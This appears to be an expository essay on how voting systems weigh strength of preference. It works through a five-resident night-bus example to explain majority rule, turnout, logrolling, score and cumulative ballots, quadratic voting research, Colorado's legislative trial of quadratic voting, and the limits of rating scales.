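Majority rule often picks the option with the larger total anyway. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, begin with a case where it doesn't, in which 51 percent of people slightly prefer candidate A and 49 percent strongly prefer B. Let λ be the share of people who prefer A, v_A how much they care on average, and v_B how much B's supporters care on average. Electing A gives the larger total if

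λ · v_A > (1 − λ) · v_B.

Dividing both sides by (1 − λ) · v_A gives λ ÷ (1 − λ) > v_B ÷ v_A. The ratio of A's supporters to B's must be greater than the ratio of how strongly B's supporters care to how strongly A's do.

On the night-bus street, the two supporters care 5.5 units each on average and the three opponents care 2, so the totals are 2 × 5.5 = 11 for the supporters and 3 × 2 = 6 for the opponents. The opponents win the vote because there are 1.5 times as many of them, but the supporters have the larger total because they care 2.75 times as much on average. If Ana's gain were +4, the supporters would care only 1.25 times as much, and the opponents would have both the majority and the larger total.

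How often a vote fails to pick the option with the largest total utility depends on whether people on one side of an issue care more than those on the other. Pivato (2014) shows that if people's utilities come from certain plausible random processes, a large population will very probably choose that option under any voting rule that elects an option able to beat each of the others head to head. This is reassuring for issues where both sides include people who care strongly, but less so for a night bus, a halal slaughterhouse or a runway, where the stakes are high for a few people who are nearly all on one side.

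### Who bothers to vote

People can also show how much they care by turning up. Voting takes time and effort, so someone who votes only to affect the result will do so if

strength of preference × chance that her vote decides the result > cost of voting.

Suppose that voting lowers a resident's wellbeing by 1.25 units and that a coin flip settles ties. One vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win, so it changes the bus's chance of passing by at most 50 percentage points. Voting is therefore never worthwhile for a resident whose stake is below 2.5, which leaves only Ana. If she didn't vote, nobody would and a coin flip would decide, so voting raises her expected gain by 5. The bus passes by one vote to none, and total wellbeing rises by 5 − 1.25 = 3.75. If the council forced everyone to vote, the bus would fail and the five residents would together lose 5 × 1.25 = 6.25.

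Krishna and Morgan show that something similar happens in large electorates. In their model, the cost of voting varies from person to person. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a person who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote. The expected ratio of votes is then

votes for A ÷ votes for B = (λ · v_A) ÷ ((1 − λ) · v_B) × (P_A ÷ P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the chances that one more vote for A or for B decides the election. In a city with the same proportions as the street, the first ratio on the right is 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.83 in favour of the bus. The ratio of chances pulls the other way, because an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that is behind. It can't put the bus behind, however. If the bus were behind, its supporters would have the better chance of casting the deciding vote, so both ratios would be above 1 and the bus would be ahead after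 all.

As the electorate grows, a single vote is less likely to decide the result, and only people who find voting almost no trouble still vote. But Krishna and Morgan prove that the expected number of voters on each side keeps growing, so luck matters less, and the probability that the option whose supporters care more in total wins approaches one. A candidate with 10 percent support can beat one with 90 percent if the minority cares, on average, more than nine times as much. Under compulsory voting, the result depends only on how many people are on each side.

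The model assumes that the burden of voting is unrelated to which side a person is on or how much she cares. But Ana may work nights and have to give up sleep to reach the polls. If voting were twice as burdensome for people in the city who support the bus as for those who oppose it, the supporters would turn out half as often for the same strength of preference. Their 11 would count as 5.5 against the opponents' 6, and the bus would lose. Turnout reflects strength of preference divided by the burden of voting, just as willingness to pay reflects it divided by the value of a dollar. Turnout therefore gives less influence to people who are short of time, as willingness to pay does to people who are short of money.

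The result also requires some people who can vote at almost no cost. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) describes a common type of model in which everyone has the same stake and faces the same cost. People on each side then vote just often enough that the chance of deciding the result is just worth the cost, which requires both sides to expect the same number of votes. Each option wins about half the time, even if 70 percent of the public prefer one of them. Because the stakes are equal, the option most people prefer also has the larger total stake behind it, and compulsory voting would almost certainly have picked it.

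Gersbach and colleagues propose paying a random sample of citizens to vote first, publishing the result, and then letting everyone else vote. In their model, a large enough sample discourages everyone else from voting, so the majority's choice wins at low cost. But the members of the sample vote whether they care a lot or a little, so the procedure removes any information that turnout might have given about the strength of preferences.

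In the published version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow the size of the electorate to vary much more. They identify conditions on people's values, voting costs and the number of voters under which the side with the larger total still wins, and show that it may not otherwise.

Both versions conclude that a simple majority is the only threshold with this property. If the bus needs two-thirds of the votes, each vote against it cancels two votes for it. An opponent's vote is therefore also about twice as likely to decide a close result, which gives opponents more reason to turn out. Together, these effects give the opponents' preferences four times the weight, so the bus would lose in the city, because 11 is less than 4 × 6 = 24. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, look for the best rule when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, and people can't pay each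 other. They conclude that votes for the two options may need different weights, with a default option that stands unless the weighted sum reaches a threshold.

It is hard to know how far this applies to national elections. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the share of people who vote falls towards zero as the electorate grows, but in many countries more than half of those eligible vote. Many of them probably vote out of duty or habit, or because a party reminded them. Organisation matters on the street too. Bo gains nothing by voting alone, but if he and Cy agree to vote, they beat Ana two votes to one, and each gives up 1.25 to avoid a loss of 2.

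### Trading votes

People who vote on many issues can also show how much they care by trading a vote on one issue for support on another. Suppose the street's residents are also voting on a pedestrian crossing outside Bo's house.

| Resident | Night bus | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −1 |
| Bo | −2 | +8 |
| Cy | −2 | −2 |
| Di | −2 | −2 |
| Ed | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +5 | +4 |
| Votes for and against | 2–3 | 2–3 |

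If everyone votes on each proposal separately, both fail. But if Ana agrees to vote for the crossing in return for Bo's vote for the bus, both pass by three votes to two. Ana gains 9 overall, Bo gains 6, and the street as a whole gains 9.

Political scientists call this logrolling. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), arguing that trades let a minority that cares a great deal prevail over a majority that hardly cares. But the traders have no reason to consider anyone else. If Ana gained only 3 from the bus and Bo only 3 from the crossing, the totals would be −2 for the bus and −1 for the crossing. They would still trade, because Ana would gain 2 overall and Bo 1, but the street as a whole would lose 3.

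Buchanan and Tullock illustrated this danger with farmers who vote on repairs to each other's roads and pay for them through a common tax. Suppose there are 100 farmers and 51 of them agree to support each other's repairs. A $100 repair costs each farmer $1, so the 51 pay $51 between them and the other 49 pay the rest. The 51 therefore gain as a group from any repair worth more than $51 to the farmer who gets it, even if it is worth less than $100. Requiring more votes for approval would reduce this waste but make it easier to block worthwhile projects.

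In a trade, each side must also be able to check that the other keeps its promise. Legislators can do this because many of their votes are public, but under a secret ballot Ana can't tell whether Bo kept his word. Political parties partly solve the problem by combining issues in one programme. A candidate who promised both the bus and the crossing would win the votes of Ana, Bo and Ed without any deal between them.

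### Approval, score and cumulative ballots

Other ballots ask voters for more than one mark. Suppose the council offers a cheaper bus that stops running at midnight, worth +7 to Ana, +1 to Ed and −0.5 to each of the others. Its total is +6.5, compared with +5 for the all-night bus. If each resident marks one favourite, "no bus" wins with three votes.

With approval voting, residents mark every option they find acceptable. If Ana and Ed approve both buses, and Bo, Cy and Di approve the midnight bus as well as no bus, the midnight bus wins with five approvals. The ballots show which options each resident finds acceptable, but not how strongly they favor or oppose each one. The opponents, Bo, Cy and Di, also have a reason not to approve the midnight bus, because if they approve only "no bus", it wins with three approvals to two for each bus. When there are only two options, approval voting is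 the same as ordinary voting, because approving both has no effect on the result.

On a score ballot, each resident rates every option, for example from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest sum wins. Suppose again that the only choice is between the all-night bus and no bus, and that one point means one unit of wellbeing. Ana gives the bus 10 and Ed gives it 1, while Bo, Cy and Di each give 2 to "no bus". The bus wins by 11 points to 6. But Bo can raise his 2 to a 10 without giving anything up. If everyone exaggerates like this, "no bus" wins by 30 points to 20, as it would in a majority vote. The same thing happens if the residents honestly take 10 to mean "my favourite" and 0 to mean "my least favourite".

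*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) compares voting methods in computer simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions, with voters including honest ones, lazy ones and several kinds of strategist. The paper scores each voter's satisfaction from 0 percent for their least preferred option to 100 percent for their favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 percent whether voters marked one option, approved several or scored them all, so the more detailed ballots brought little or no improvement. But this measure can't show whether the people with the most at stake did better, because Ana and Ed both score 100 percent when the bus runs.

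Heitzig and Simmons also point out that a majority that votes strategically can ignore everyone else under almost all common methods. To prevent this, they propose leaving some decisions partly to chance. In one method, the Nash Lottery, voters rate the options, and the options' probabilities are those that maximise the sum of the logarithms of each voter's expected rating. Multiplying all of Ana's ratings by ten only adds a constant to this sum, so it doesn't change the result. If each resident rates the option they dislike at zero, the bus's probability p maximises 2 log p + 3 log(1 − p), so p is 40 percent. This equals the supporters' share of the voters, and Ana has no reason to exaggerate. But the bus would have the same chance if she gained 1 from it instead of 10.

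Cumulative ballots give each person several votes to divide among options or put on one. Illinois used them for more than a century to elect its lower house. Each district had three seats and each voter three votes, so slightly more than a quarter of the voters could secure a seat by giving all their votes to one candidate. The same idea works for separate issues. Suppose each resident has two votes to use on the bus and the crossing. Ana puts both on the bus and Bo puts both on the crossing. Ed casts one vote for each proposal, while Cy and Di both cast one vote against each. Both proposals pass by three votes to two without anyone having to trust anyone else.

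Cy and Di can respond by putting all four of their votes against the bus, which then loses four votes to three. Each extra vote on an issue uses up just one of a voter's votes, so a voter who cares only about the results does best to put them all where one more is worth the most to her. Ana would put both votes on the bus whether she cared ten times as much about it as about the crossing or only three times. Her ballot shows which issue matters more to her but not by how much. Storable votes, which people can save for later decisions, and quadratic voting are attempts to get more out of a limited number of votes.

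### The case for counting everyone the same

Some defenders of the ordinary ballot think it should leave out strength of preference even if voters could report it perfectly. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *On Political Equality* that "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a review of the book, takes him to mean that one person, one vote matters more to democracy than majority rule. On this view, Bo should have as much authority over his street as Ana, even though he cares less about the bus.

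One reply is that the sum of honest scores also treats people equally. It ignores who gave which score, as May's condition about swapping ballots requires, and anyone who cared as much as Ana would have as much influence. But a person with mild views on everything would have little influence on any decision, although the laws bind her as much as anyone else. Giving everyone an equal budget of votes avoids this, because she can spend as much as Ana. The stronger reply is that equal ballots don't guarantee equal power. Heitzig and Simmons note that a faction with 49 percent of the seats in a parliament may be unable to influence any decision. Similarly, if Ana is always one of two against three, she never gets her way, even though her vote counts equally.

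Defenders also argue that people will exaggerate how strongly they feel. On an ordinary ballot with two options, a voter can do no better than vote for the one she prefers, whatever other people do, but on the score ballot Bo gains by turning his 2 into a 10. This is a good reason not to count claims of strength that people can make without giving anything up, but it doesn't rule out every way of measuring strength. A resident who turns out to vote gives up time, and one who trades a vote gives up a say on something else. Ordinary ballots also lose some of their advantage when there are three or more options, since voters may then abandon a favourite that can't win.

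In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl considered the hardest case for majority rule, in which a minority cares intensely and the majority is nearly indifferent. He thought probably no one would apply majority rule in every such case. But according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, he also wrote that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." In the notes' account, he rejected both American judicial review and the equal representation of states in the U.S. Senate as solutions. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, who may or may not care more than other people. Dahl thought minorities were safer when most citizens shared basic values, because politicians then discarded the most objectionable policies before any vote.

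Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to stay in and chat. Some theorists would say that he should obviously have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey don't accept that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense. They also complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for departing from majority rule and appeals only to stability. They similarly criticize Henry Mayo, who conceded that it would go against common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority to overrule a passionate minority of almost the same size, but offered no justification beyond saying that such cases would not arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities.

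Kendall and Carey think intensity matters largely because people who lose on something they care about may stop cooperating. A good political system, in their view, should help each side anticipate how the other will react. They doubt that ordinary voters can do this in an election, and prefer a legislature whose members meet constituents, lobbyists and each other every day. Such a legislature gives representatives a reason to find out how strongly people feel, and each citizen still has one vote.

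But the trouble a group would cause is a poor measure of how much it stands to lose. Ana would lose a great deal without the bus but might walk home, while Bo might lose little and still organise a protest. A legislature that responds to the risk of resistance would give way to Bo.

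## Quadratic voting: buying votes from a budget

A cumulative ballot can't show how much more Ana cares about the night bus than about the crossing, because every extra vote costs her the same. Under quadratic voting (QV), each extra vote for the same option costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the second vote adds 3 credits, the third 5 and the tenth 19. A resident stops buying when the next vote costs more than it is worth to her, so the number she buys depends on how much she cares.

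### How many votes each resident buys

Suppose each extra vote changes the bus's chance of running by 2 percentage points, and a credit saved for later decisions is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing. Ana gains 10 units if the bus runs, so a vote is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units to her, or 20 credits. She buys the tenth vote for 19 credits but not the eleventh for 21. A vote is worth 4 credits to Bo, Cy and Di, who each buy two and turn down the third at 5 credits. A vote is worth 2 credits to Ed, who buys one. The bus gets 11 votes for and 6 against, a margin of +5, which equals the sum of the residents' gains and losses.

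The general rule takes a few steps. Let g be a voter's gain, p the chance that one more vote decides the result, and q the value of a credit to her. If she casts v votes, they raise her expected wellbeing by pgv and cost her qv². One more vote adds pg to the benefit and about 2qv to the cost, because v² has a slope of 2v. She stops when the two are equal:

pg = 2qv, so v = (p ÷ 2q) × g.

With the numbers above, p ÷ 2q is 1, so each resident's votes equal her gain. Other values of p and q would multiply everyone's votes by the same factor and leave the winner unchanged, but only if p and q are the same for all voters.

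In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested quadratic prices for decisions about quantities, such as how much to spend on a park. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a related scheme in 1980. According to Posner and Weyl's *Quadratic voting and the public good*, the economist Glen Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions in 2012.

### Why the price has to be a square

If v votes cost v^a credits instead of v², the voter stops buying votes when pg = qa·v^(a−1), so the number she buys is proportional to g^(1/(a−1)). The table shows the number of votes for several values of a, scaled so that Ed always casts one vote.

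| Cost of v votes | Ana | Bo, Cy and Di (each) | Ed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | +100 | −4 | +1 | +89 |
| v² | +10 | −2 | +1 | +5 |
| v³ | +3.16 | −1.41 | +1 | −0.08 |
| v⁵ | +1.78 | −1.19 | +1 | −0.79 |
| v^a, a very large | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

When the cost is v³, votes are proportional to the square root of the gain, and the bus narrowly fails. As the exponent a rises further, everyone casts nearly the same number of votes, and the result approaches a headcount. When a is below 2, people with strong preferences have too much influence. At 1.5 the bus runs, as it should, but Ana and Ed would also outvote 25 opponents like Bo, who together would lose 50 units. At 1.1, Ana would cast almost ten million times as many votes as Bo, and as a approaches 1, the person who cares most decides alone.

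Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that no other price works, even outside this family. Among all smooth costs that rise ever more steeply with the number of votes and are the same for votes in favour and against, only quadratic costs always make the side with the larger total win, whatever the voters' gains and losses, the number of voters, and the value of p.

Suppose one resident would gain 10 from a proposal and five others would lose 2 each. The gains and losses cancel, so the votes must cancel too. Otherwise, a tiny change in someone's gain could make the total positive while the proposal still failed, or the reverse. The resident who gains 10 must therefore cast five times as many votes as each of the others. The same argument applies to any combination of gains and losses, so votes must be proportional to value. People buy votes until the next one costs what it is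 worth to them, so the price of the next vote must rise in proportion to the number already bought. This happens only when the total cost of v votes is proportional to v².

### Does everyone have the same chance of deciding the result?

This proof assumes that all voters agree on p. Goodman and Porter (2021), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, point out that the case for QV depends on voters sharing this knowledge. Suppose Bo, Cy and Di expect a closer result than Ana and Ed do, and think each vote raises their side's chance of winning by 4 percentage points instead of 2. A vote is then worth 8 credits to each of them, so they buy four votes each, and the bus loses by 12 votes to 11.

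Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop the assumption that p is the same for everyone. In their model, each of N voters knows her own value and the distribution of values in the population, but not any other voter's value. Lalley and Weyl look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody can do better by buying more or fewer votes. They also let the outcome shift gradually when the vote is very close, as it might if a narrow result led to a recount. In equilibrium, voters do not all have the same chance of deciding the result.

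In a city where the average resident gains from the bus, almost everyone expects it to win. If its lead were small, many opponents could each afford to overturn the result alone, and would try to. If its lead were so large that nobody would try, no vote would have a real chance of mattering, and supporters would have no reason to buy any. The lead therefore settles at a level where only people with almost the strongest possible objection to the bus, whom Lalley and Weyl call extremists, find it worthwhile to overturn the result. An extremist buys enough votes to defeat the bus by herself, while everyone else buys a tiny number, very nearly in proportion to their gain or loss.

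The chance that any given voter is an extremist is roughly proportional to 1/N², so the chance that the city has at least one is roughly proportional to 1/N. A city ten times as large is about a tenth as likely to have one. Without an extremist, the side with the larger total almost certainly wins, so the expected loss of wellbeing also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Lalley and Weyl note that, as competition grows, markets for private goods approach efficiency at the same rate.

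The two sides' values may also balance exactly, for example because rival candidates shape their platforms to split the electorate. Nearly everyone then buys votes in proportion to how much they value the outcome, and there are no extremists. Lalley and Weyl prove that the loss still disappears as the population grows, and conjecture that it too shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

These results only partly answer Goodman and Porter. Voters in the model no longer need to have the same chance of deciding the result, but the model still assumes they all know how values are distributed across the population. In later work, Weyl allowed for uncertainty about the distribution, collusion and voters who aren't fully rational, and seldom found more than a very small loss. But he relied on approximations, and he is QV's main advocate.

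Bharat Chandar and Weyl used numerical methods to study smaller populations. They found that the loss under QV was rarely more than a few percent, whereas majority rule could lose nearly everything. On a street of five, though, if Bo knows that Ana feels strongly, he may decide that his two votes are pointless and keep his credits. The night-bus figures illustrate the rule but don't predict what five real neighbours would do.

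### What a credit measures

The derivation also assumes that q, the value of a credit, is the same for everyone. Suppose a credit is worth five times as much to Ana as to her neighbours, because the city will soon vote on her clinic and her rent. A vote on the bus is now worth 4 credits to her instead of 20, so she buys two votes instead of ten. The total falls to 2 + 1 − 6 = −3 and the bus fails, although nobody's gain or loss from it has changed. Ana's votes show how much the bus matters to her compared with the other things she could spend credits on.

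Lalley and Weyl avoid this problem by defining the best outcome as the one with the highest total value measured in credits. They assume that society has distributed credits in a way it considers fair, such as equally. By that standard, rejecting the bus at −3 is correct, although someone who adds up wellbeing would still approve it at +5. Giving everyone equal credits is therefore a way of comparing people, much like Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to divide each rater's numbers by their standard deviation.

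If people buy votes with money, q is the value of a dollar to each of them, and votes are proportional to willingness to pay. Ana and Bo would each pay $20 to get their way, so they buy the same number of votes. If Ed casts one vote for the bus, Ana casts two for it, Bo and Cy each cast two against it, and Di casts one against it. The bus loses by two votes, and it also lost when the council added up the dollars. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version of the cash scheme, in which each voter gets back an equal share of what the others paid. The refund doesn't depend on a voter's own votes, so it doesn't change how many she buys.

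Lalley and Weyl accept that using money may be unjust when wealth is unequal, citing Ben Laurence and Itai Sher, and Josiah Ober. They see this as a drawback of an earlier scheme by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Groves, which is hard to run without real money. Using money does the most harm when rich and poor people are on opposite sides. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's town, where poor people swim and rich people play tennis, the tennis players could outbid a majority of swimmers.

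Equal credit budgets solve this problem, but they may still disadvantage people who depend heavily on public decisions. A resident who needs the bus, the clinic and the local school must spread her credits over all three. A neighbour who drives and pays for private schooling and healthcare can spend most of his credits on keeping buses off the street.

### Fixed budgets and few issues

If voters have only one issue to spend credits on, quadratic voting gives the same result as majority rule. With 100 credits and no other use for them, each resident casts ten votes, so the three residents against the bus defeat the two in favor by 30 votes to 20.

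With several issues, voters can show what matters most to them. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, give a simple model, which Weyl suggested to them. If a voter thinks every vote has the same chance of mattering on every issue, she does best to cast

votes on an issue = √budget × value of the issue ÷ √(sum of her squared values).

The next table applies this to the bus and the crossing outside Bo's house, with a budget of 100 credits each.

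| Resident | Gain from bus | Gain from crossing | Votes on bus | Votes on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −1 | +10.0 | −1.0 |
| Bo | −2 | +8 | −2.4 | +9.7 |
| Cy | −2 | −2 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| Di | −2 | −2 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| Ed | +1 | +1 | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| Total | +5 | +4 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

Both proposals pass narrowly, although both would fail under majority rule. Cy and Bo would each lose 2 units from the bus, but Cy casts almost three times as many votes against it because he has nothing more important to spend his credits on. If a sixth resident with Cy's views moved in, both proposals would fail, even though they would still raise total wellbeing by 3 and 2 units. Multiplying all of Ana's values by ten wouldn't change her ballot.

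Casella and Sanchez note that votes would track value more closely if the square root in the formula were similar for everyone, which could happen if there were very many issues. A person who cares little about one set of proposals may care a lot about the next. Georgescu and colleagues describe a suggestion by Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos to use a single budget for several referendums, perhaps every five years.

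Georgescu and colleagues also study elections in which people spend a fixed budget on votes for or against several options, and one option wins. Casting 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. They prove that an option can lose even if at least half the voters rank it first, which is the protection for minorities that QV's supporters want. But they also prove that a voter can sometimes do better by giving another option more votes than she gives her favourite. If Ana thinks the all-night bus can't win, she may be better off spending her credits on the bus that stops at midnight.

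### Storable votes and four California propositions

Storable votes are a simpler way to let people concentrate their influence. In the version for large elections, each voter has one ordinary vote on every proposal plus one bonus vote to use on any of them. Ana would add hers to the bus and Bo would add his to the crossing. The bonus vote shows which issue someone cares about most, but not how much more they care about it than the others, and the ordinary votes limit the bonus vote's influence.

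Casella and Sanchez tested storable votes and QV in May 2016 with California residents whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed inattentive or confused participants, 306 people remained in the storable-votes group and 313 in the QV group. Participants voted on four propositions that were then candidates for the state's November ballot:

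- allowing bilingual classes in public schools again;
- requiring state law enforcement officers to check immigration status and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities;
- making teachers work five years instead of two before they get tenure;
- requiring voters' approval for public infrastructure projects that cost more than $2 billion.

Each participant also divided 100 points among the propositions by how important each was to her. The researchers treated the points as her values, so the best outcome on each proposition was the one favoured by the side whose supporters had given the proposition more points in total. To make the votes matter, they promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

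They used a simplified form of QV. A participant could cast one vote on each of the four propositions, or vote on only three with a weight of 1.2 each, two with a weight of 1.5 each, or one with a weight of 2. These weights are roughly the votes per proposition that a participant could buy by splitting four credits equally among the propositions she voted on.

On all four propositions, the side with more people also won under both storable votes and QV. The closest contest was over immigration. In the storable-votes group, 129 people opposed the proposition and 125 supported it, but the supporters had given it 4,340 points and the opponents 3,468. The bonus votes should have helped the supporters, but they widened the opponents' lead to 181 votes against 170. Some supporters who considered immigration their top priority used their bonus vote elsewhere, while some opponents used theirs on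 immigration although another issue mattered more to them. The numbers were small enough that this could have been chance. In the QV group, the proposition lost by 124.6 to 124.4.

Two groups of voters are too few to judge a voting system, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group. They did this under four assumptions about how people use their votes, ranging from their actual choices to half-random behaviour. They then adjusted the draws because the two groups happened to differ on immigration. The table gives the averages after that adjustment. "Possible gain" is the improvement over random decisions if the side with more points always won.

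| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | 29% | 38% |
| Share of the possible gain under majority rule | 84% | 91% |
| Share of the possible gain under the new system | 91% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority win in which the total fell | 22% | 17% |

Both systems did better than majority rule, by about seven percentage points on average. Before the adjustment, majority rule already captured 95 percent of the possible gain in the QV group, and QV raised this to 98 percent. None of the average gains before the adjustment was statistically significant. In 31 percent of the simulations in which a minority won something, QV produced a lower total than majority rule. Adding an ordinary vote on each proposition to QV reduced this share to 18 percent and hardly changed the average gain.

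The participants also used QV less precisely than the theory assumes. About 40 percent put all their points on one proposition, but only 24 percent would have done so if they had followed the formula. In the researchers' statistical model of their choices, about half of the participants picked a number of votes that didn't match their points.

Because everyone had 100 points, the measure of success, like equal credits, treated someone who barely cared about any of the propositions the same as someone who cared a great deal about all four. The experiment can therefore show whether a voting system follows people's priorities, but not whether it gives enough weight to people with more at stake overall.

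In laboratory experiments, researchers assign each participant a payoff, so they know in advance how much each one values the outcome. Lalley and Weyl summarise two such studies, one by Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang and one by Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues. Participants didn't vote exactly as the equilibrium predicts, but their votes were generally proportional to their values, with some noise, and the results were much closer to the best outcome than under majority rule. These findings support the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about public decisions, where voters first have to work out what a proposal is worth to them. Researchers have also used QV in opinion surveys.

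### Colorado's legislature

Posner and Weyl, in *Voting Squared*, propose QV for democratic politics. They think existing remedies for the flaws of majority rule, such as supermajorities and judicially protected rights, cause their own problems, like gridlock or corruption. But Lalley and Weyl call high-stakes political uses speculative and advise against them until people have tried QV on a smaller scale.

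Colorado's Democratic lawmakers began a trial of quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills should get money from the state budget. In the first round, each House Democrat had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, enough for 10 votes on one bill or 5 votes on each of four. Nobody spent all 100 on one bill. Roberts reports in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law* that the practice continued for several years and alarmed some legislators whose bills it had killed. Kendall and Carey had hoped that legislators would learn how strongly their colleagues felt from daily dealings with them, but Colorado's party leaders got this information from a bar chart.

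RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that ran the system, emailed each member a personal link, added up the votes and destroyed the individual score sheets. The conservative Public Trust Institute and a resident, David Fornof, sued in July 2023. In January 2024, Judge David Goldberg ruled in Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024) that the system violated the state's open meetings law. He found that sending votes to a third party, which then reported the totals to everyone, amounted to a "serial meeting", rejecting the legislature's argument that members had never met because they allocated their tokens alone. He also found that lawmakers had used a secret ballot to adopt a position, which the law forbids. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that he thought this made it harder for the public to hold representatives accountable for their votes.

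Goldberg called QV a useful tool for a legislature with limited time. He barred only the version that did not comply with the law, and left lawmakers to decide how to make it comply. The case doesn't show whether QV led to better budgets. Nobody separately measured how much each bill mattered to each member, and without the score sheets, researchers can't study how individual members spent their tokens.

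### Collusion and control of the agenda

A drawback of public ballots under QV is that they help people collude. Suppose Ana spends 100 credits on ten votes for the bus, and her sister spends 100 on ten votes for a clinic. If each instead casts five votes for the bus and five for the clinic, the totals stay the same but each sister spends only 50 credits, because each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last. As with any trade of votes, though, each sister can check that the other keeps her promise only if the ballots are public.

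Groups can also change the result by coordinating. Suppose Bo, Cy and Di agree to treat each other's losses as their own. Each now acts on a loss of 6 instead of 2, so a vote is worth 12 credits to each of them and each buys six. Their 18 votes beat the 11 that Ana and Ed cast separately. If Ana and Ed make the same agreement, they cast 11 votes each, and the bus wins by 22 to 18. A fully united side's vote total is its total stake times its number of members, so headcount matters again. If the same total loss of 6 were spread over six united opponents, they would cast 36 votes and the bus would lose. One person who registered several times would have a similar advantage.

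Weyl's analysis of collusion assumes that members of a group want to maximise their combined wellbeing. They should therefore split their votes equally, which minimises the total cost. Georgescu and colleagues doubt that people would be so selfless. If Ana and Ed split their 11 votes equally, their total cost falls from 101 credits to 60.5, but Ed's own cost rises from 1 credit to about 30. Georgescu and colleagues count collusion as beneficial only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The sisters' deal meets this test, but Ana and Ed's doesn't unless she repays him.

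Lalley and Weyl argue that QV is much less fragile than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, in which even a very small group can distort the result. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, supports giving everyone the same number of points to spend across many elections, but identifies collusion as the main concern. Unions, churches and parties already coordinate their members' votes, and they would have more to gain from doing so under QV. A secret ballot doesn't stop members from voting together out of loyalty.

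The blogger also points out that who sets the agenda matters more under a fixed budget. Suppose the opponents of the bus add a proposal to close Ana's clinic, which would leave her 24 units worse off and affect no one else. By the budget formula, she spends most of her credits defending the clinic, and her votes for the bus fall from 10.0 to 3.8. The clinic stays open, but the bus goes from winning by 0.5 votes to losing by 5.7. Under majority rule, the clinic proposal would have had no effect on the bus.

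A city could require signatures from many residents before a proposal goes on the ballot, or let an independent body decide which proposals qualify. Longer budget periods would help too, because one hostile proposal would use up a smaller share of Ana's credits. But voters would have to save credits for proposals that nobody has made yet, and a resident who expected more threats to her clinic would have less to spend on the bus.

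## Rating scales, and experiments that set them against budgeted votes

Opinion surveys usually ask respondents to read a proposal and pick one of a few ordered answers, and rarely give them a budget. The psychologist Rensis Likert developed this format in his 1932 dissertation, and researchers still call such a question a Likert item. Suppose the council asks the five residents about the night bus on a 7-point scale, where 1 means "very strongly against", 4 means "neutral" and 7 means "very strongly in favor". If one step stands for one unit of wellbeing, a resident's answer should be 4 plus her gain.

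| Resident | Gain from the night bus | 4 plus gain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | 14 | 7 |
| Bo | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cy | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Di | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ed | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | +1 | 5 | 3.6 |

The average is 3.6, below the midpoint, so the council concludes that the street is against the bus. Without the ceiling the average would be 5, one point above the midpoint. The whole difference comes from Ana, who would need a 14 on a scale that stops at 7, and who would tick the same box whether she gained 3 or 100.

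The residents could let each step stand for more, but everyone else's ratings would then be less precise. If a step were worth 3⅓ units, Ana's gain would fit exactly. Bo, Cy and Di would round 3.4 down to 3, Ed would round 4.3 down to 4, and the average would be exactly 4.

People don't seem to use long rating scales well, which limits how much adding steps can help. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found seven steps best for scales running from opposition to support.

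### Unequal steps and group averages

Suppose everyone on a neighbouring street ticks 4. That street averages 4.0 and looks keener on a bus than Ana's street, which averages 3.6. But the numbers are only labels for ordered boxes. If the top box counted as 14, Ana's street would average 5 and have the higher average, even though the boxes would be in the same order and everyone would have ticked the same ones.

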